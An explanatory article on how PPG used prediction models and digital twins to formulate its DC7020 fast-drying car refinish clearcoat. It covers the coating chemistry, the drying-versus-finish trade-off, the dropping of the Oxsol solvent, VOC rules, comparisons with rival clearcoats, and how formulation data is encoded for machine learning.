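# How PPG uses AI to develop new paint formulations

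## The January 2026 report and how paint formulations work

In January 2026 John Keilman reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the American paint maker PPG had used artificial intelligence (AI) to find the recipe for a fast-drying clearcoat, the transparent top layer of a car's paint, which adds gloss and protects the colour beneath. *Manufacturers Use AI to Boost Efficiency*, a digest from the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a US trade body, summarises the article. PPG's scientists built a database of the properties of all the company's products, "overlaid with the laws of chemistry". They then asked the AI for a quick-drying clearcoat for vehicles, and it returned a combination of ingredients that PPG now sells as Deltron Premium Glamour Speed Clearcoat. According to NAM, the product cut drying time in half.

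PPG makes paints, coatings and specialty materials. It is based in Pittsburgh and says it operates in more than 70 countries (PPG, 2025). Its net sales in 2025 were $15.9 billion, according to the trade magazine *Coatings World* (Savastano, 2026).

NAM places the request to the AI "about a year" before the article, which would leave only a few months before PPG announced the product's US launch on 7 May 2025. "About a year" seems more likely to be a round figure, since a new car paint has to pass laboratory and workshop trials before sale. Doble (2026) adds in *Beyond ChatGPT*, a short commentary from the same month, that the AI suggested the combination within minutes and that PPG's scientists had not tried it before. Doble appears to be retelling Keilman's article, so the commentary does not independently confirm the account.

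The product is used in refinishing, which means repainting a vehicle after it has left the factory, usually to repair collision damage. Training slides from AirKnowledge, a US government site on air pollution, show primer at the bottom, then the coloured basecoat, then the clearcoat on top. A car factory can bake an empty metal body at high temperature. A repair shop works on finished cars with tyres, wiring and plastic trim, so its paint must harden at room temperature or in a mild oven, typically at about 60°C (140°F). The next car has to wait while the paint hardens in the spray booth.

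### What is in a two-part clearcoat

A formulation is the recipe for a coating, listing its ingredients and the amount of each. PPG has not published the formulation of the new clearcoat, but its *Premium Glamour Clearcoat* (2023) gives mixing and drying instructions for an older related product, DC5050, that show how such products generally work. The painter mixes three parts clearcoat, one part hardener and one part thinner by volume. The mixture stays thin enough to use for about four hours at 20°C, a period painters call the pot life.

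The can of clear holds the resin, the polymer that becomes the solid film. In most refinish clearcoats of this type, called acrylic urethanes, the resin is an acrylic chain with hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom joined to a hydrogen atom) attached at intervals. The resin largely determines the hardness, gloss and weather resistance of the finish. It also determines how runny the liquid is. Long chains give a firm film early because they need few links to lock together, but they make the liquid thicker, so it needs more solvent before it can be sprayed.

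The hardener's molecules carry isocyanate groups, which are made of nitrogen, carbon and oxygen. Each isocyanate group can bond to a hydroxyl group on the resin to form a urethane link, hence the name. Manufacturers sell the resin and hardener in separate cans because they start reacting as soon as they meet. Isocyanates are a health hazard, and I-CAR, which trains the collision repair trade, lists them among the reasons for painters to wear protective suits.

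Solvent makes the mixture thin enough to spray and then evaporates from the film. In the DC5050 mixture, solids make up about 48% of the weight and 41 to 42% of the volume, so more than half of what the painter sprays evaporates. Most of these solvents are volatile organic compounds (VOCs), carbon-based ingredients that evaporate and can add to smog, and the law limits them. Paint makers blend solvents that evaporate at different speeds. The safety data sheet for another maker's product, *Acrylic Urethane Clearcoat* (2024), lists 30 to 50% acetone, which evaporates very fast, with 15 to 30% xylene and small amounts of trimethylbenzene, which evaporate more slowly. PPG sells five thinners for DC5050, from "fast" for a cool workshop to "ultra slow" for one above 98°F (37°C).

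A catalyst speeds up the reaction between resin and hardener without being consumed. Formulators often use a tin compound, and a fraction of a percent is enough to change the result. More catalyst hardens the film sooner and shortens the pot life.

The remaining additives each correct a specific weakness. The same safety data sheet lists less than 1% of a benzotriazole, a type of compound that absorbs ultraviolet light and so slows sun damage. Other common additives help the wet film spread evenly or release foam. For DC5050, PPG also offers a matting agent to reduce the shine and a flexibiliser for parts that bend.

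### Drying and cure

Two processes, drying and curing, turn the wet film into a solid. During drying, solvent evaporates and the remaining resin thickens. This does not change the film chemically, so fresh solvent would dissolve it again. During curing, which can finish long after the film feels dry, the resin and hardener react and link their molecules into a hard network that will no longer dissolve.

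PPG's timetable for DC5050 shows how evaporation and curing overlap. At 20°C, dust stops sticking to the surface after 60 to 90 minutes, mostly because of evaporation. A worker can handle the part after four to five hours. Masking tape can't be applied until the next day, because it pulls on the film and only a fairly complete network will resist it. Heat speeds up both processes, and 30 minutes at a metal temperature of 60°C replaces the overnight wait.

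Everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish drying from curing. NAM refers to the new clearcoat's "drying time", while PPG's launch release refers to "fast curing times" for the same product, with a headline figure of five minutes in the oven. The difference matters to a chemist because a faster solvent speeds drying but does little for curing, while extra catalyst speeds curing but does nothing to remove the solvent.

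### Why fast drying tends to spoil the finish

A spray gun applies paint as droplets, which leave the fresh coat bumpy. Surface tension pulls the bumps flat if the film stays liquid long enough. Otherwise, the bumps harden into a texture that painters call orange peel.

S. E. Orchard worked out the speed of this levelling in the early 1960s. For ripples a distance $\lambda$ apart on a film of thickness $h$, with viscosity $\eta$ and surface tension $\gamma$, the height of the ripples falls to about 37% of its starting value in the time

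$$\tau = \frac{3\,\eta\,\lambda^4}{16\,\pi^4\,\gamma\,h^3}$$

PPG's figures for DC5050 imply a wet coat roughly 80 micrometres thick. For ripples 5 millimetres apart and a typical surface tension of 0.03 newtons per metre, $\tau$ is about 8 seconds while the paint is about as runny as olive oil (0.1 pascal-seconds). At ten times that viscosity it is 78 seconds, and at a hundred times, about the viscosity of honey, it is 13 minutes. The paint passes through all of these viscosities as it solidifies. The film also gets thinner as solvent leaves, and because $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the cube of the thickness, a film half as thick takes eight times as long to level. Almost all of the useful levelling therefore happens early, and anything that makes the viscosity rise faster reduces it.

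Solvent and air also have to escape from the film. If the top of the film sets first, it forms a skin over liquid that still contains solvent. In the oven, that solvent turns to vapour and pushes through the skin, leaving pinholes and tiny craters. Solvent that stays trapped can seep out over the following days and dull the gloss. This is why painters pause between coats, for 5 to 10 minutes with PPG's DC5050. DNA Paints' *Custom Clear TDS*, a data sheet from another manufacturer, includes instructions meant to "ensure proper solvent outgassing".

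The options that manufacturers sell to painters reflect the same trade-off. DNA Paints offers its High Flow thinner for the slowest drying and says in its *Diamond Clear TDS* that the thinner "promotes premium leveling". PPG's quickest hardener for DC5050 cuts the bake from 30 minutes to 20, but PPG calls it "more applicable for small parts" and does not allow it over one of the two compatible basecoats. PPG gives no reason, but a plausible one is that on a large panel the first strip sprayed would begin to set before the painter had finished the last. Faster drying can also reduce working time. 4CR, another refinish supplier, warns that replacing its ordinary thinner with its "active thinner" cuts a product's pot life by about half. None of these documents compares measured gloss at different drying speeds, so the case for the trade-off rests mainly on the physics, though the data sheets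 suggest that paint makers work around it.

PPG's own customer magazine, *Refinisher* (2025), says the trade "generally accepted that there would be a negative trade off elsewhere" when a product improved in one respect. The article then promotes PPG's low-energy products as the exception. Doble says more bluntly that fast-drying paint looks worse, and presents this as a fixed rule that AI has broken.

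Fast clearcoats existed long before this project. Axalta, a rival manufacturer, told painters in *Standocryl Clear PFC 20* (2014) that they could halve a 20-minute bake at 55°C by replacing the thinner with a "fast dry agent". PPG was already selling a "high-velocity" clearcoat, which it described as having "excellent gloss" in *Velocity Premium Clearcoat* (2023). Faster drying tends to worsen the finish, but formulators can reduce this effect by changing several ingredients together. PPG's task was hard because it had to meet several demands at once. Chemical Processing's *How PPG Is Using AI to Crack Coatings Formulation*, based on a visit to the company's research centre, reported that the team wanted quick drying and a high-quality finish while eliminating an industrial solvent called Oxsol.

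### Changing a recipe a little at a time

A formulation chemist usually starts with an existing product that comes close to the target. The chemist changes one ingredient or one amount, mixes a small batch, sprays some test panels and measures properties such as gloss, hardness and drying time, then uses the results to choose the next change. Reusing parts across products keeps the work manageable. For example, PPG's two older clearcoats, DC5050 and the high-velocity one, take the same four hardeners.

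To shorten the bake, a chemist might add more catalyst, but the film then hardens sooner and traps solvent. A faster-evaporating solvent escapes in time but leaves orange peel. A resin with shorter chains flows better and needs less solvent, but the film stays soft for longer, so the chemist has to adjust the catalyst again. There may be a good recipe that changes all three, but a chemist who changes one ingredient at a time and keeps only the improvements will never find it if each change alone makes the paint worse.

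Chemists have long known about this problem, and statistical methods for planning experiments let them vary several ingredients at once. Those methods still cover only a small share of the possible recipes, because the number grows so quickly with each added ingredient. Ten ingredients at five possible levels each give 5¹⁰ recipes, or nearly 9.8 million. A laboratory that made and sprayed 20 of them every day of the year would need more than 1,300 years. An experienced chemist would rule out many of those recipes as useless, but experience also narrows the search in unhelpful ways. Daniel Connor, PPG's global technical director for automotive refinish, told Chemical Processing that AI can show even skilled engineers options they could not or would not have considered.

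Jun Deng, a PPG technical manager who works on refinish clearcoats, made the same argument to Keilman: "It is impossible for a human to search every possible combination." She said AI or machine learning helps her team see a "vast amount of potential candidates".

### Prediction models, digital twins and generative AI

A computer can estimate the properties of a paint recipe without anyone mixing it. It does this with a prediction model, which learns from past tests how formulations relate to their measured properties. The idea extends beyond PPG. A review covered in European Coatings' *Machine learning transforms design of surface coatings* (2026) describes models that connect formulation and processing conditions with properties such as adhesion, hardness and durability.

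PPG uses "digital twin" to mean a computer model that links a product's formula to its performance. According to NAM, the product development team spent several years making these twins and then added "algorithms reflecting chemistry principles". Cooper (2023), in a study of AI in product development, describes digital twins as models that "digitally mimic products or components" and names GE and Siemens as users. PPG's twins model how a formula behaves, though the term is usually associated with machinery. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they simulate every molecule in the paint.

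PPG has not disclosed what the "laws of chemistry" in its database are. The phrase could describe any rule that stops a model from giving physically impossible answers. European Coatings' *Physics-informed AI models tackle coating corrosion prediction* (2026) reports on a proposal to use such rules for corrosion. The proposed approach combines constraints from physics with learning from data and is meant to make digital twins more reliable. It is not known whether PPG's system is similar.

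Generative AI learns from existing examples, such as text, molecules or recipes, and produces new ones. A prediction model only scores the recipes it is given, so a complete system also needs a way to propose them. A generative model could do this, but so could a plain search program that tries many combinations and keeps the best. It is disputable how well the word "generative" fits the clearcoat project.

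### A new formulation or a new molecule

The accounts of PPG's work describe AI as helping to develop new paint recipes, not as inventing a chemical. NAM uses the phrase "chemical combination" and explains that Deng's remark about combinations refers to the ingredients the company uses. Doble also describes a combination that the scientists had not tried. Chemical Processing describes models that link formulation to performance and can generate thousands of formulas at once. When the team moved on to a second, low-VOC clearcoat, the model led it to three resins and a range of suggested proportions.

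The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Robots and AI Are Working Together to Bring You Better Medicines* makes a similar distinction for everyday goods, describing toothpaste and perfume as "carefully crafted" recipes that are more than simple mixtures. A new recipe can behave in a new way even when every ingredient is familiar. For example, a senior executive at the cosmetics company L'Oréal told Reuters, in a story carried by Tuoi Tre News as *From shampoo to cookies, consumer products get an AI makeover* (2026), that the company had used AI to identify molecules in its skincare products that it could reuse in shampoo.

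To make a new molecule, chemists have to find a way to synthesise it, learn how it behaves and what harm it might do, and then produce it in quantity. They can mix a batch of a new formulation of known ingredients the same day. New formulations are also far more common than new molecules. According to the AirKnowledge slides, the refinish trade has more than 65,000 formulations for 13,000 colours. Being new therefore does little to distinguish a car paint, and PPG's clearcoat is interesting because of how it performs.

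A paint company can make a new polymer resin from familiar building blocks. PPG's chemists may have done so for this product or an earlier one, but the formula is secret, so outsiders can't rule it out or confirm it. No public account describes the AI as having designed a resin or any other new substance.

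## The fast-drying clearcoat PPG developed with AI

PPG's full name for the product is Deltron NXT DC7020 Premium Glamour Speed Clearcoat, which combines two terms that are near opposites to a car painter. According to PPG's advice to refinishers, a glamour clear dries more slowly than a speed clear, flows more and shows less orange peel. PPG wanted DC7020 to dry like a speed clear and have the finish of a glamour clear, without using the solvent Oxsol.

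In *A Message from our Chairman and CEO*, the foreword to PPG's 2025 sustainability report, Tim Knavish calls DC7020 the first product PPG developed with AI and machine learning "to meet full commercial specifications". That wording suggests there may have been earlier AI-assisted formulations that fell short. PPG's launch release of May 2025 promotes short bakes and high gloss but doesn't mention AI.

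### What Oxsol does and why makers are dropping it

In refinish paint, the trade name Oxsol usually means parachlorobenzotrifluoride (PCBTF), a benzene ring with a chlorine atom and a carbon atom bonded to three fluorines. It reacts so slowly in the lower atmosphere that it adds very little to smog, and in 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted it from the legal definition of a VOC. It evaporates at about the same rate as butyl acetate, a standard paint solvent. Acetone, another common exempt solvent, evaporates roughly six times as fast, so using a lot of it risks a rough finish.

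The exemption is valuable because of the way US rules count solvent. For a paint that contains no water, the regulated figure is

$$\text{VOC content} = \frac{\text{mass of VOC}}{\text{volume of paint} - \text{volume of exempt solvent}}$$

If a mixed clearcoat is 40% solids and 60% ordinary solvent by volume, and the solvent weighs 870 grams per litre, the clearcoat's VOC content is 522 grams per litre (4.4 pounds per US gallon). Replacing half the solvent with Oxsol leaves 261 grams of VOC in each litre. Dividing that by the 0.7 litres that are not exempt gives 373 grams per litre (3.1 pounds per gallon). To reach 250 grams per litre, the limit for clearcoats in the strictest US districts, the chemist would have to replace almost three-quarters of the solvent.

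The objection to Oxsol is its toxicity. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program reported liver tumours in mice that had breathed PCBTF for two years. California added PCBTF to its list of cancer-causing chemicals in 2019, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies it as possibly carcinogenic to humans. In November 2024 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted to phase PCBTF out of car refinishing, and allowed higher VOC levels in some coatings in the meantime. Paint makers have less reason to use Oxsol in Europe, where the law defines a VOC by its boiling point and gives PCBTF no exemption.

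Neither PPG's launch release nor Chemical Processing gives the company's own reason for dropping the solvent. PPG also left it out of a new sealer, which the leaflet *DAS402X Series Acrylic Urethane Sealers* (2025), from the same month as the DC7020 launch, promotes as "formulated without OXSOL solvents". The leaflet doesn't mention AI, and if DC7020 was PPG's first AI-developed product to reach full specification, the company's chemists presumably reformulated the sealer without it. That job was easier because a sealer goes under the colour and doesn't have to supply the final gloss.

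A chemist who removes Oxsol from a clearcoat can either replace it with ordinary solvent, which raises the VOC content, or use less solvent overall, which requires a resin that stays thin at higher concentration. Both changes affect how quickly the film thickens, and so how easily bubbles escape.

An article on PCBTF-free clearcoats in PCI, a coatings trade magazine, treats bubbles as a central problem. The film holds the most bubbles just after spraying. Those wider than about 50 micrometres can rise and burst while the paint is still runny. Smaller ones may dissolve, because surface tension squeezes the gas inside. The extra pressure is $2\gamma/r$, where $\gamma$ is the surface tension and $r$ is the bubble's radius. It is about 12% of atmospheric pressure at a radius of 5 micrometres and about 1% at 50. The dissolved gas then has to diffuse out, which is usually quick in films thinner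 than 30 micrometres, but hand spraying often leaves spots thicker than 90.

Paint makers often recommend slower hardening to prevent these blisters, which painters call popping, but this makes a body shop's work take longer. PCI considers combining fast cure with resistance to popping the biggest challenge for coatings producers. DC7020's brief required much the same combination.

### What the VOC claim covers

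PPG says that DC7020 "meets National Rule requirements", referring to the EPA's country-wide limit on VOCs in car refinish coatings. National Tool Warehouse's *Euro KWIK Clearcoat 5 Liter P39224*, a retailer's product page, gives the limit as 5.0 pounds per gallon for basecoat and clearcoat systems. Two older PPG clearcoats were already well below it. PPG's data sheet *Deltron NXT DC4000 Velocity Premium Clearcoat* (2023) lists 4.11 pounds per gallon in the standard mix, and PPG's *CONCEPT® 2021 Urethane Clear* (2016) lists 4.2.

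California and some other places apply a much stricter limit of 2.1 pounds per gallon, which PPG calls "Rule 2.1". The launch release covers two product lines. The cheaper one, Super Value SC300, comes in a version for those areas, but PPG doesn't claim that DC7020 does. In an October 2025 dealer notice, PPG (2025) suggested DC7020 as the replacement for a discontinued product called Low VOC Speed Clear, but warned that it was "not a direct offset". A shop in an area with the stricter limit would need to check the rules before switching.

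PPG's environmental claim for DC7020 is that it saves energy, since a shorter bake burns less fuel. The release does not support calling it a low-emission breakthrough. Removing Oxsol protects painters from a suspected carcinogen, but it does not by itself lower the VOC figure and may raise it. The low-VOC clearcoat is a separate, later project.

### Four formulas, of which three met the specification

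Keith Moquin, who leads digital work in PPG's science and technology group, told Chemical Processing that the AI system produced four "models" for the Deltron project and that three met the specification. The "models" were probably formulas that the team mixed and tested, because a prediction model can't meet a paint specification.

Three out of four is a good result if the specification was as demanding as the brief suggests, but the sample is very small. If each formula had the same independent chance of passing, this result would be statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The team, with chemists taking part, also narrows down the thousands of formulas its models generate before this last step. Moquin's figure is therefore the pass rate for the selected formulas, not for all the formulas the models generated.

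The article also has a problem with dates. It names an AI platform called Knowledge Navigator as the key tool for finding the formulation, but says PPG developed the platform in autumn 2025 and launched it that October. DC7020 was already on the market by then. The magazine evidently treated separate pieces of work as one, though the three-of-four figure comes from a named PPG manager and may well be right.

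### The launch date and the drying figures

PPG announced the US launch on 7 May 2025, but Doble says the product launched in March. Both dates could be correct if PPG began supplying some shops before the announcement, but its press release doesn't mention earlier sales. May 2025 is the safer date because it comes from the manufacturer.

According to PPG's release, the clearcoat dries in five minutes at 140°F (60°C) or in under 60 minutes at room temperature. The release includes no comparison with other products. The comparisons come from summaries of the *Wall Street Journal* article. Doble writes that heated drying fell from about 30 minutes to about five, and that air drying takes under an hour, compared with roughly two hours for competing products. NAM says only that the new combination cut drying time in half.

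These accounts are consistent if NAM's "half" refers to air drying, which takes one hour instead of two. Baking takes five minutes instead of 30, a cut of five-sixths. Doble compares the air-drying time with competitors' but does not say whether the 30-minute bake is for a competitor's product or one of PPG's own.

Both baselines are realistic for an ordinary clearcoat. R-M (2019), at the time a refinish brand of the German chemical company BASF, gives the same times for its DC5995: 30 minutes at 140°F, or two hours at room temperature before anyone handles the part. PPG's older glamour clear, DC5050, also needs a 30-minute bake, as does the clear described in Axalta's *Standocryl® 2K Premium Clear* (2013). Other products were already quicker. When PPG advertised a different clearcoat in 2026, the company used 20 minutes at 60°C (140°F) as the standard bake. Against that baseline, DC7020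 saves 15 minutes instead of 25.

Bake times on data sheets normally start when the metal reaches the target temperature. In its sheet for DC4000, PPG tells painters to allow extra time for heating, and the same probably applies to DC7020. If a panel took ten minutes to warm up, the full bake would take 15 minutes instead of 40. The shop would still save 25 minutes a car, but the bake would be a little over a third as long rather than a sixth.

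The figure of "under 60 minutes at room temperature" is harder to interpret because the release doesn't specify the stage of drying. For DC4000, PPG lists 15 to 25 minutes to dust-free, four to six hours to air-dry and 12 to 16 hours before taping. PPG's rival Axalta advertises air drying in 30 to 45 minutes on the first page of its current data sheet, *Spies Hecker® HS Speed Clear Coat 8820*, but later calls for two to four hours before polishing or assembly and eight before the shop returns the car.

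### Other fast clearcoats

PPG had been working on fast-drying clearcoats for at least 25 years. Its patent *Fast drying clear coat composition with low volatile organic content* (Kania and Thomas, 2000) described a car clearcoat that could cure at room temperature with a VOC content below 4.0, preferably about 3.5. To achieve this, Kania and Thomas redesigned the acrylic resin.

PPG went on to sell several fast-drying clearcoats. Coatings World's *PPG launches Deltron DC2000* (2011) reported a clear that air-dried in 20 to 25 minutes without baking. In promotional text in FenderBender's *Speed-Focused Clears for High-Production Performance* (2019), PPG put the time at 30 minutes and also offered DC3000, a clear with a nine-minute bake at low temperature. Going from nine minutes to five is a much smaller step than going from 30 to five. DC3000 is probably the fairest comparison, because PPG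 first planned to replace it with DC7020. PPG then decided to keep both, without giving a reason in its notice to dealers.

PPG's rivals also had fast-drying clearcoats. R-M's DC5800 2.0 CTR Clear (2021) needs 20 to 30 minutes at 140°F, only slightly less than an ordinary clear. Honda's 2016 list of approved refinish products also includes BASF's "Energy Saving Speed Clear", but without drying times.

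Axalta was further ahead. *Permasolid® Speed-TEC HS Speed Klarlack 8810* (2023), a German-language data sheet from its Spies Hecker brand, gives drying times of 30 to 55 minutes at 20°C or 10 to 15 minutes at 40 to 45°C. *Standocryl VOC Xtreme Plus Clear K9600*, from Axalta's Standox brand, lists the same times. Standox's *The Xtreme System* explains that the patented technology in a related clearcoat uses moisture in the air as well as heat to speed up drying. Isocyanates react with water and form extra links in the film. Painters therefore have to pay attention to the weather, and Axalta specifies different hardeners for different humidity levels for the newer 8820.

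| Clearcoat | Date of figures | Bake | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPG DC7020 | 2025 | 5 min at 60°C | under 60 min, stage not defined |
| Coatings World on PPG DC2000 | 2011 | none | 20–25 min, stage not defined |
| PPG DC4000 | 2023 | 10 or 20 min at 60°C, depending on hardener | 4–6 h to polish |
| R-M DC5995 | 2019 | 30 min at 60°C | 2 h to handle |
| R-M DC5800 | 2021 | 20–30 min at 60°C | 1.5–2 h to handle |
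| Spies Hecker 8810 | 2023 | 10–15 min at 40–45°C | 30–55 min, stage not defined |
| Axalta 8820 | 2026 | 5 min at 60°C | 2–4 h to polish |

The bake times in the table are for different temperatures. Chemists often assume that a reaction roughly doubles in speed for every 10°C increase. By that rule, DC7020's five minutes at 60°C would become about 14 minutes at 45°C or 20 minutes at 40°C, while Spies Hecker's clearcoat takes 10 to 15 minutes in that temperature range. The conversion is rough because evaporation and humidity follow different rules, and the two companies may not mean the same thing by "dry". Even so, it suggests that Axalta was selling a clearcoat about as fast as DC7020 in Europe two years before PPG's launch.

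DC7020's speed was therefore not new to the industry, although it may have been new for a premium clearcoat in PPG's American range. PPG could still claim that the combination of speed, finish and freedom from Oxsol was new, but Axalta now offers a similar clearcoat, 8820, in the United States. In its sheet for 8820, Axalta promises "no compromise" between speed and appearance and lists exempt solvents at 0.0% of the mixture. US law treats PCBTF as exempt, so that figure effectively rules out Oxsol. The VOC content is 3.6 pounds per gallon, lower than DC4000's. Axalta revised the sheet in May 2026, so it doesn't show that 8820 was on sale before DC7020.

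### The European clearcoat D8178

On 2 March 2026 PPG launched another fast clearcoat, Deltron D8178 Rapid Low Energy, for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to PPG (2026), it dries in five minutes at 50°C or ten minutes at 40°C. At 20°C it is dust-free after 15 minutes and ready to polish after 45. By the same rule of thumb, D8178 would need two and a half minutes at 60°C, half as long as DC7020.

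PPG's launch release for D8178 mentions only "new drying technology", not AI, so it doesn't support calling the product a second success for the system behind DC7020. PPG may still have used AI to develop D8178, since it left AI out of the DC7020 release as well. If it didn't use AI, its conventional methods produced an even faster clearcoat within a year.

PPG also published more about how it tested D8178. It says 21 body shops in seven countries carried out hundreds of repairs during the trials. It claims energy savings of up to 60%, but that figure is for air-drying D8178 instead of baking a standard clearcoat for 20 minutes at 60°C, so it doesn't apply to DC7020's five-minute bake.

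### What PPG has not disclosed

PPG keeps DC7020's formula secret, so outside chemists can't tell whether the AI found an unusual combination or a modest variation on DC3000 or DC4000. The patent of 2000 shows that PPG already knew how to speed up drying by changing the resin. Much of the improvement might come from using a familiar resin with a better-chosen solvent blend and catalyst.

PPG also hasn't disclosed the rejected candidates, why the fourth formula failed, how the other two that passed compared with the one on sale, or how many recipes chemists discarded before testing. The reason for the failure matters when judging the system, because narrowly missing the gloss target would be a much smaller error than producing a clearcoat that never hardened.

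PPG has not released a side-by-side test of DC7020 against its older clears or a rival's, using the same panels, film thickness and definition of "dry". Such a test would show whether the finish matches that of a slow-drying glamour clear. Matching that finish is the hardest part of the brief and has the weakest public evidence. PPG describes the finish as "high-gloss", but it described DC4000 in similar terms in 2023.

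PPG also has not said how long its chemists would have needed to develop DC7020 without AI. The "minutes" in Doble's account cover only the search, not the laboratory work that followed or the years spent on digital twins.

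## Turning paint records into data a model can use

Before PPG's chemists could search for a clearcoat by computer, the company had to put its old records into a form that software can read. In PPG's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Vincent Morales, then chief financial officer, said the company had digitised much of its data "a couple of years ago" and called the work "very time consuming". NAM says the digital twins took several years to build, which may include this step. Morales thought the work put PPG "certainly in the front row in the industry". However, *AI in Action Across the Coatings Value Chain* (Johansson, 2025) describes coatings companies digitising lab notebooks and formulas by 2018, so electronic records did not by themselves set PPG apart.

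PPG says its technical staff can search an archive of more than half a million reports and experiments from decades of research. That figure doesn't measure the data behind its prediction models. One report might contain dozens of recipes or none, and much of the archive presumably concerns other products, such as coatings for aircraft and ships. PPG has not said how many clearcoat recipes its models learned from. Chemical Processing says only that the digital twin uses "historical data". For the later Knowledge Navigator platform, it lists electronic lab books, product data sheets, formal reports and quality records as sources.

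Tim Knavish, the chief executive, told investors that the AI behind the clearcoat used no public data and was built by "scraping all of our internal formulations" from 100 years of work. Records from the early decades are probably of little use for this product, because isocyanate-cured car clearcoats became common only late in the twentieth century. PPG is also protective of its data. At an industry panel covered in PCI's *Inside the AI Shift in Coatings* (2025), a PPG representative in the audience said the company would not point "something like ChatGPT at our NDA-controlled data".

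Knavish said PPG developed its formulation AI internally, "working with a few partners", but did not name them in that answer. Carnegie Mellon University, which is also in Pittsburgh, could plausibly have had a role in the clearcoat, but no first-hand source confirms reports of a collaboration. The nearest documented work is by Ansatz AI, a start-up founded by two Carnegie Mellon professors. It began as a consulting firm and later released formulation software. Opdyke's *CMU Startup Helps Formulators with Complex Design Problems* names Procter & Gamble as the development partner for that software. PPG does work with universities on other subjects, and its *Research Partnerships* describes a project with Lawrence Technological University to cure powder coatings by laser.

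### One recipe as a row of numbers

A prediction model needs numerical inputs, so each test in the archive has to become a row in a table. The table below shows two invented clearcoats, with each row displayed as a column to save width. Recipe A's 250-gram batch contained 120 grams of resin solution, so the resin solution's share is 120/250, or 0.480. The six shares add up to one.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
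|---|---|---|
| Resin solution | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Hardener | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Butyl acetate | 0.240 | 0.238 |
| Acetone | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Catalyst solution | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Flow additive | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Bake temperature (°C) | 60 | 60 |
| Bake time (min) | 20 | 20 |
| Dry film thickness (µm) | 50 | 50 |
| Gloss of baked panel (gloss units) | 91 | 84 |
| Hardness of baked panel (pendulum seconds) | 85 | no record |
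| Touch-dry time of unbaked panel at 20°C (min) | 22 | 14 |

The shares and process settings are the model's inputs, and the three measurements are the outputs it learns to estimate. For recipe A:

$$x = (0.480,\ 0.200,\ 0.240,\ 0.074,\ 0.002,\ 0.004,\ 60,\ 20,\ 50), \qquad y = (91,\ 85,\ 22)$$

The hardness figure is the time a pendulum resting on the film takes to stop swinging. It swings for longer on a harder film.

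Because the shares add up to one, no ingredient's share can change alone. Recipe B has twice as much catalyst as recipe A, so it has less butyl acetate, the solvent. A chemist would attribute the faster drying to the extra catalyst, but the reduced solvent could explain these two rows equally well.

The same constraint causes trouble in a simple straight-line model of the six shares:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_6x_6$$

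Adding 10 to every coefficient from $b_1$ to $b_6$ and subtracting 10 from $b_0$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so nobody can read an ingredient's effect from its coefficient. The statistician Henry Scheffé avoided this problem in 1958 by dropping $b_0$.

Chemists can also add ratios that matter to the reaction. Suppose 600 grams of the resin solution contain one mole of hydroxyl groups (a mole is a fixed, very large number) and 240 grams of the hardener contain one mole of isocyanate groups. Recipe A uses 120 grams of resin solution and 50 grams of hardener, which contain 0.200 moles of hydroxyl and 0.208 moles of isocyanate, so the ratio of isocyanate to hydroxyl is 1.04. Given this ratio, the model doesn't have to infer the balance between the two groups from the ingredient weights.

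### Product codes and chemical descriptors

The table above identifies each ingredient only by name. A company that uses thousands of raw materials would need thousands of columns, and almost every entry would be zero. *A Physics-Informed Hybrid Forward-Inverse Machine Learning Framework for High-Dimensional Sparse Recipe Reconstruction* (2026), a study of textile dyeing, combines similarly sparse recipes with process settings and colour measurements.

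Identifying ingredients by name or product code works for familiar ones, but a new resin gets a new column that was zero in every past recipe, so the model has no basis for estimating its effect. The alternative is to describe the ingredient by its chemistry, such as its molecular weight or the number of reactive groups per molecule.

In another invented example, resin R1 has a molecular weight of 3,000 and gives a clearcoat that dries in 30 minutes. R2 is otherwise alike but has a molecular weight of 6,000 and dries in 20 minutes. A chemist wants to try R3, at 5,400. If the model has only the resin codes, its best prediction is the average of the other two, 25 minutes. A straight line relating drying time to molecular weight gives 22 minutes, which makes chemical sense because longer chains firm up sooner. But descriptors help most with ingredients similar to those already in the data, and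 the same line predicts a drying time of zero for a resin at 12,000.

European Coatings' *QSPR models forecast Tg across diverse polymer libraries* (2026) represents each of 250 polymers with 17 molecular descriptors and compares several methods of predicting the glass transition temperature, at which a polymer changes from hard and glassy to soft. A small neural network was the most accurate. This task is easier than predicting a clearcoat's properties because each polymer was considered on its own.

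In a mixture, the modeller has to combine the descriptors of several ingredients, and the obvious way is to average them by weight. If butyl acetate has an evaporation rate of 1 and acetone a rate of 6, the average for the solvent in recipe A is

$$\frac{0.240 \times 1 + 0.074 \times 6}{0.240 + 0.074} \approx 2.2$$

A single solvent with an evaporation rate of 2.2 would match recipe A's average but behave differently. In recipe A, most of the acetone leaves early, while the butyl acetate stays and keeps the film liquid, which helps it level. To capture this, a modeller has to keep the solvents separate or add a number for the spread of their evaporation rates.

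Descriptors also require knowing an ingredient's chemistry. Suppliers often sell additives under trade names without disclosing their chemistry, so the paint maker may have only a code for them. A model can use both, with descriptors for resins and solvents and codes for the rest. PPG has not said how it encodes its ingredients.

### What goes wrong with old records

A chemist who measures a gloss of 84 may decide the recipe has failed and skip the hardness test, which would explain the gap under recipe B. Gaps like this are not random, so if the data team deletes incomplete rows, the model learns mostly from the good films. If the team fills the gap with the average hardness, the model learns that a rejected film was as hard as any other. It is safer to train a separate model for each property on all the rows that have it, and to record why a test is missing. The gaps are also partly due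 to the work of collecting data. *Accelerated Coatings Development with High Throughput Technology and Digital Infrastructure* (San Miguel Rivera, Caderaio and colleagues, 2024) describes collecting formulation data at Dow, which supplies paint ingredients, as "exhaustive, time-consuming".

Ratings by eye cause a different error. Suppose a strict inspector scored most of a company's fast-drying clearcoats for orange peel and a lenient one scored most of the slow-drying ones. A model trained on the scores would exaggerate the damage that fast drying does to the surface. *Advanced Digital Data Capture and Analysis Tools Replacing Traditional Visual Performance Ratings* describes Dow's solution, which is to photograph panels at standard imaging stations and calculate the ratings with software. The stations also store the experimental details with each picture, so Dow can rescore old panels if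 it improves the software. A January 2026 article in PCI covers Dow's use of large language models, which are AI models trained on text, to turn subjective comments about applying paint into structured data. This makes the comments easier to compare, but it can't restore details that the painter left out.

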